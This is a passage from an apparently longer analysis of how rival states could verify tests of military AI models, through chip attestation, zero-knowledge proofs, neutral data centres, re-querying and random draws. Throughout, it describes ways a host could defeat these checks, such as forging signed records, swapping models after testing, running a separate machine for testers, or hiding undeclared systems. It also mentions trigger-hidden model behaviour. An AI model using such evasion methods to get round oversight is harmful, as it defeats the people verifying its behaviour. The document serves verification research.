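3. The chip fingerprints the model and the program, runs the test and releases only the agreed result.
4. It signs a statement containing both fingerprints and the result.
5. Once the model is in service, the chip in headquarters signs a second statement with the fingerprint of the model it is running, and the visitors compare the two.

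If the chips are sound, the first statement proves that a known test ran on a particular file, and the second proves that a particular machine was running the same file at a particular time. With a new statement every day, visitors would notice a change of model within a day. They might also see evidence that the host acted on a bad result, because the failed model's fingerprint would disappear from later statements.

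The visitors learn little beyond the result, provided the host limits how often they can test. Without a limit, someone could keep varying the questions and build a detailed picture from individually harmless answers, as with the thresholds of the plutonium machine at Los Alamos.

The signed record can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret. In commercial use, these features mainly protect a customer's data from hackers and from the company that rents out the machine. In a joint demonstration, the government that might cheat owns the machine and has state laboratories. If it extracted the key, it could sign a valid record of a test that never took place. Scher and Thiergart point out that NVIDIA did not design Confidential Computing to resist advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips have not had enough real-world testing to justify much confidence.

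When Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, the feature also worked on only one chip at a time. Llama-3.1 405B, the public model that three safety institutes tested that autumn, takes up about 810 gigabytes in its usual form, so it would need at least eleven of NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Scher and Thiergart rated this way of matching a tested model to a deployed one as medium in feasibility and estimated that it would take one to four years to develop.

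#### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack and colleagues propose moving the most sensitive step from the host's building to a neutral data centre that both sides would build and monitor. The host's machines would produce commitments to everything they compute, and the host would then take the underlying data to the centre. Computers there would check the data against the commitments, run the rival's secret tests and release only a verdict, so neither side would see the other's material.

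The plan suits a decision-support model fairly well, because the army could deliver its records weeks after using them. But Harack and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows whether such a data centre is possible, since it has to let two rivals monitor it constantly while keeping out both of their intelligence services. They estimate that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and a more robust system would take one to three years of intense work.

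### When one side made the chip

If an American host presents a test record signed by an American chip, a Chinese visitor could reasonably reply that Washington might have obtained the key from the manufacturer or had a hidden function built in. An American visitor in Beijing would say the same of a Huawei chip. A host that uses its rival's chips would instead worry that they might leak its model or stop working in a crisis.

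This is a strong objection. Harack and colleagues count AI chips among the most complex objects people make, and say that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, also lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside the chip.

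As with circuit boards, the two sides could take apart a random sample of chips from each batch. But they would need to recognise a hidden change among billions of components, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its published design as an open research problem.

A better answer is to rely on a small device that is simpler than an AI chip. Engineers could attach it to the network cables, where it would fingerprint all the data that passed. The device would not need the most advanced components, so the two sides could build it together in an older factory, much as Britain and Norway designed their information barrier together. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and install devices like this within months, though they leave open what the network version would cost at scale. However, each device would fingerprint only the data on its own cable,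 so inspectors would still have to make sure that the machine had no other connection, and they could not do that from abroad.

The two sides could also use two separate checks, one that each of them trusts. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a cheat has a 20 percent chance of defeating one check and a 5 percent chance of defeating the other. If the checks are independent, the chance of defeating both is

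0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

Assuming that the two checks are independent is optimistic when the host controls the building. If every trick that beat the stronger check also beat the weaker one, the chance of beating both would be 5 percent, the same as for the stronger check alone, so the weaker check would add nothing.

Finally, the host could give inspectors physical access. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, and think inspectors could be observing evaluations in less than a year. This may well be the sensible choice for a commercial model, but an army willing to give foreign inspectors access to its decision-support model would have little need for a surrogate.

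### Proving the result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. It lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The host first commits to its model's weights. The visitors send a crisis scenario, and the host returns the model's answer with a proof, a short file that the visitors check against the commitment. If the host had used different weights or edited the answer, the check would almost certainly fail. The visitors have to trust the mathematics and their own checking software, but not the host's machine.

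Observers see the answers, and from a few hundred of them a rival would learn a good deal about how the host's staff will see a crisis. To prevent this, the host could include the grading in the proof and reveal only the final score. But a program would then have to do the grading, and the safety institutes' grading models often missed unacceptable answers.

The main obstacle is speed. Harack and colleagues judge that attestation is fast enough for large-scale use today but that zero-knowledge proofs are too slow. They cite zkLLM, a system presented in 2024 by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, who reported that it could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes.

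Proving a model's answers to 300 escalation scenarios, at 15 minutes each, would take 75 hours on one machine, and 30,000 would take about ten months. If proving time grew in proportion to the model's size, a 405-billion-parameter model would need nearly eight hours per scenario, or more than three months for 300. Additional machines would shorten this. These speeds are too slow for proving every answer a busy headquarters receives, but an army tests each version of a model only occasionally and can wait a week for the proofs. Zero-knowledge proofs may therefore become practical for testing well before they are practical for constant monitoring.

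Even a perfect proof applies only to the committed model, and officers could be using a different one. Warhead inspectors had a similar difficulty showing that the object before them had ever been a real bomb.

### Questioning the model in use

The simplest way to check which model is running is to repeat the test questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest this for models that outsiders can query remotely. If the answers are similar enough to the earlier ones, evaluators can be more confident that it is the model they tested.

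Suppose the testers have kept the original answers and can turn off the model's randomness, so that the same model should nearly always answer in the same way. Suppose also that the host has swapped in a model that differs on 5 percent of scenarios. The chance that 60 randomly chosen questions all produce matching answers is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046,

so the testers would notice the swap about 95 percent of the time. If the new model differs on only one scenario in a thousand, 60 questions would expose it about 6 percent of the time, and the testers would need roughly 3,000 questions to be 95 percent sure of catching it.

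Random questions are especially poor at finding a change that somebody has hidden behind a trigger, such as the assistant's name in AuditBench.

This check needs no new technology, but it reveals more to the rival than the other checks do, because the rival queries the fielded model itself. It also works only if the connection reaches that model. A host could keep one model on a machine for foreign testers and run a different model for its officers.

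Harack and colleagues describe a check on records of actual use that would make this trick harder. The host's machines commit to every question and answer as they occur. The rival chooses a random sample only afterwards. A neutral data centre then reruns those exchanges on the tested model and reports whether the answers match.

The host does not know which exchanges the rival will pick, so it cannot prepare only those. It could still keep a second machine that records nothing. Exact reruns on different machines are also difficult, although Harack and colleagues think engineers could manage them with effort.

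### Drawing systems from a list

An army may have dozens of AI systems, and checking all of them would be expensive and intrusive. A rival can instead check a few chosen at random and draw a conclusion about the rest.

Suppose an army declares 50 systems and says that it has tested every one, when in fact it never tested five. An inspector draws ten at random and asks for a test record tied to each system. The inspector misses the problem only if all five untested systems are among the 40 left undrawn. The chance of that is

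(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.31.

The inspector has about a 69 percent chance of drawing at least one untested system. The chance depends heavily on how many systems the army failed to test.

| Systems drawn from 50 | Chance of finding at least one if five are untested | Chance if only one is untested |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 10% |
| 10 | 69% | 20% |
| 20 | 93% | 40% |
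| 30 | 99% | 60% |

A second independent draw of ten raises the chance of finding an untested system from 69 percent to about 90 percent, if the army has not tested the skipped systems in the meantime. Random selection is likely to expose an army that often skips its tests, but it is much less likely to find a single untested system, which could be a model used to advise on nuclear weapons. The two sides would do better to check the few most dangerous systems every time and draw at random from the others.

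These figures assume that the inspector can recognise an untested system. A forged test record would let an untested system in the draw go undetected, so the method depends on attestation or one of the other ways to tie the demonstration to the fielded system.

#### Silos, lotteries and a public draw

A state could conduct such a draw by itself. Patton and Podvig call this approach demonstrative verification in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The state makes a public promise, publishes a procedure for proving that it is keeping the promise, and carries out that procedure where anyone can watch. No other government has to sign anything or send inspectors.

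Their main example is a state with 300 missile silos that promises to load no more than 100. It works like this:

1. The state publishes a list of all 300 silos and keeps a second, secret list of the 200 that it says are empty.
2. It adds a random number to each secret entry and publishes the 200 fingerprints.
3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks two of the fingerprints. The source could be the EuroMillions lottery, or a service at the University of Chile that draws on earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport.
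4. The state reveals those two entries, and anyone can check them against the fingerprints. Two different silos are a sign that the state has not padded the list by entering the same one repeatedly.
5. The random number also settles which of the two silos the state will open the next day, in front of satellites and a live video camera.

If the state had secretly loaded 150 missiles, at least 50 of the 200 supposedly empty silos would be full. Each demonstration would then have at least a 25 percent chance of selecting a full one. Over five years, or ten demonstrations, the chance of exposure would be at least 94 percent.

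The printed example shortens each fingerprint to eight characters, but a state should publish all 64. With only eight, a cheat could wait for the draw and then use an ordinary gaming computer to find a false entry whose fingerprint matches the published one, probably within minutes.

Patton and Podvig apply the idea to missiles, stored warheads and satellites. Some of it would carry over to AI. For example, an army could publish fingerprints of its systems and be required to produce test records chosen by lottery. However, an open silo is visible to satellites and reveals almost no secrets, while a model's test results can't be checked from space.

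Timing is also less favourable for AI tests than for missiles. Removing a missile from its silo takes hours, so a draw one day ahead leaves too little time to cheat unnoticed. An army that learned on Monday that the lottery had picked an untested model could test it overnight and present the record on Tuesday. To prevent this, the army would have to publish a fingerprint of every test record before the draw. The records would also need a signature that outsiders trusted, which brings back the problem of the chip. Patton and Podvig present the approach as a complement to treaty verification.

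### Systems that are not on the list

Now suppose the army leaves its five untested systems off the list and declares only the 45 it has tested properly. An inspector who draws ten of these, or even all 45, will find nothing wrong, so the chance of catching the army falls from 69 percent to zero.

Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into checking that a state's declarations are true and checking that they leave nothing out. Fingerprints, attestations, proofs and random draws all help with the first task. For the second, they propose accounting for the use of known data centres and looking for hidden ones. They focus on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which are hard to conceal.

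Running a powerful model is a much smaller project than training one from scratch. An army could download a public model, adapt it and run it on a few servers in a basement. Scher and Thiergart think it would be very difficult to control every machine able to run a given model, even if the model needed more than 64 advanced chips, and probably infeasible if it ran on consumer hardware.

People may know things that satellites cannot detect. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to be effective, and note that neither needs new technology. Harack and colleagues doubt that whistleblowing would work for armies or secret government projects, because the state can restrict the secret to loyal people, threaten their families, or keep it from anyone inspectors are likely to meet. Their view is more convincing for a military system, since armies already choose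 and monitor the people who handle their secrets.

A declaration still gives intelligence services a list to check their findings against. If a rival learns of an unfamiliar model in a Chinese or American headquarters, it can demand to see the matching entry on a list the owner has sworn is complete. If there is no entry, the owner has broken its word. Without the list, the rival would know only that the model exists. Harack and colleagues recommend basing agreements on declarations for this reason.

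### How far this reaches into military AI

Harack and colleagues think that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same five years.

An inspector might confirm that a drone carries an approved model, but its owner could load a different one the next day. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. The drone could display a fingerprint of its current model, but someone would need physical access to read it, probably at a neutral site. Engineers might also lock one model permanently to one device, but few armies would accept being unable to update it. Both ideas rely on hardware that is still speculative.

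The decision-support model is an easier case in one respect, because it stays in a building instead of flying into enemy territory, but protecting its secrets is no easier. Harack and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, advise states to keep AI data centres away from weapons and other sensitive sites, so that inspectors can enter without seeing anything else. But a model that advises commanders may have to run in the command post, where an army would be least willing to admit a foreign engineer. For the most secretive users, Harack and colleagues suggest data centres in shipping containers. Both sides could inspect a container before the army moved it to an undisclosed place, although somebody would still have to monitor it there.

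Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules that states might one day verify. They are hopeful about the long term, but they expect that a determined state could get around checks based on chips and attached devices until research has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart likewise say most of the methods they review need years of development, but they think a government that prioritized the work could have minimal versions in months.

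Pilots would show which of these estimates are realistic. Baker and colleagues say pilot programmes are needed in general, but their examples, voluntary commitments by companies and collaborations between AI safety institutes, would not involve an army. Harack and colleagues advise governments to make it politically possible for academics from all countries to work on verification, and suggest that an agreement could begin with neutral inspectors and exempt some sites at first. The United States and China could start with these steps without revealing much, and Bucknall and colleagues judged verification research easier for rivals to share than evaluations.

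A public model would be very useful for such a pilot. The organisers could tell the host team to cheat in ten of twenty rounds, for example by swapping the model after the test, forging a record or leaving a machine off the list. The visitors would see only the signatures, proofs and draws, and would then judge which rounds were honest. Twenty such rounds would give a first estimate of how often visitors catch a cheat, which the 2009 warhead exercise could not provide because its hosts were honest. As with planted faults, the rounds would also show each side which tricks the other had missed.
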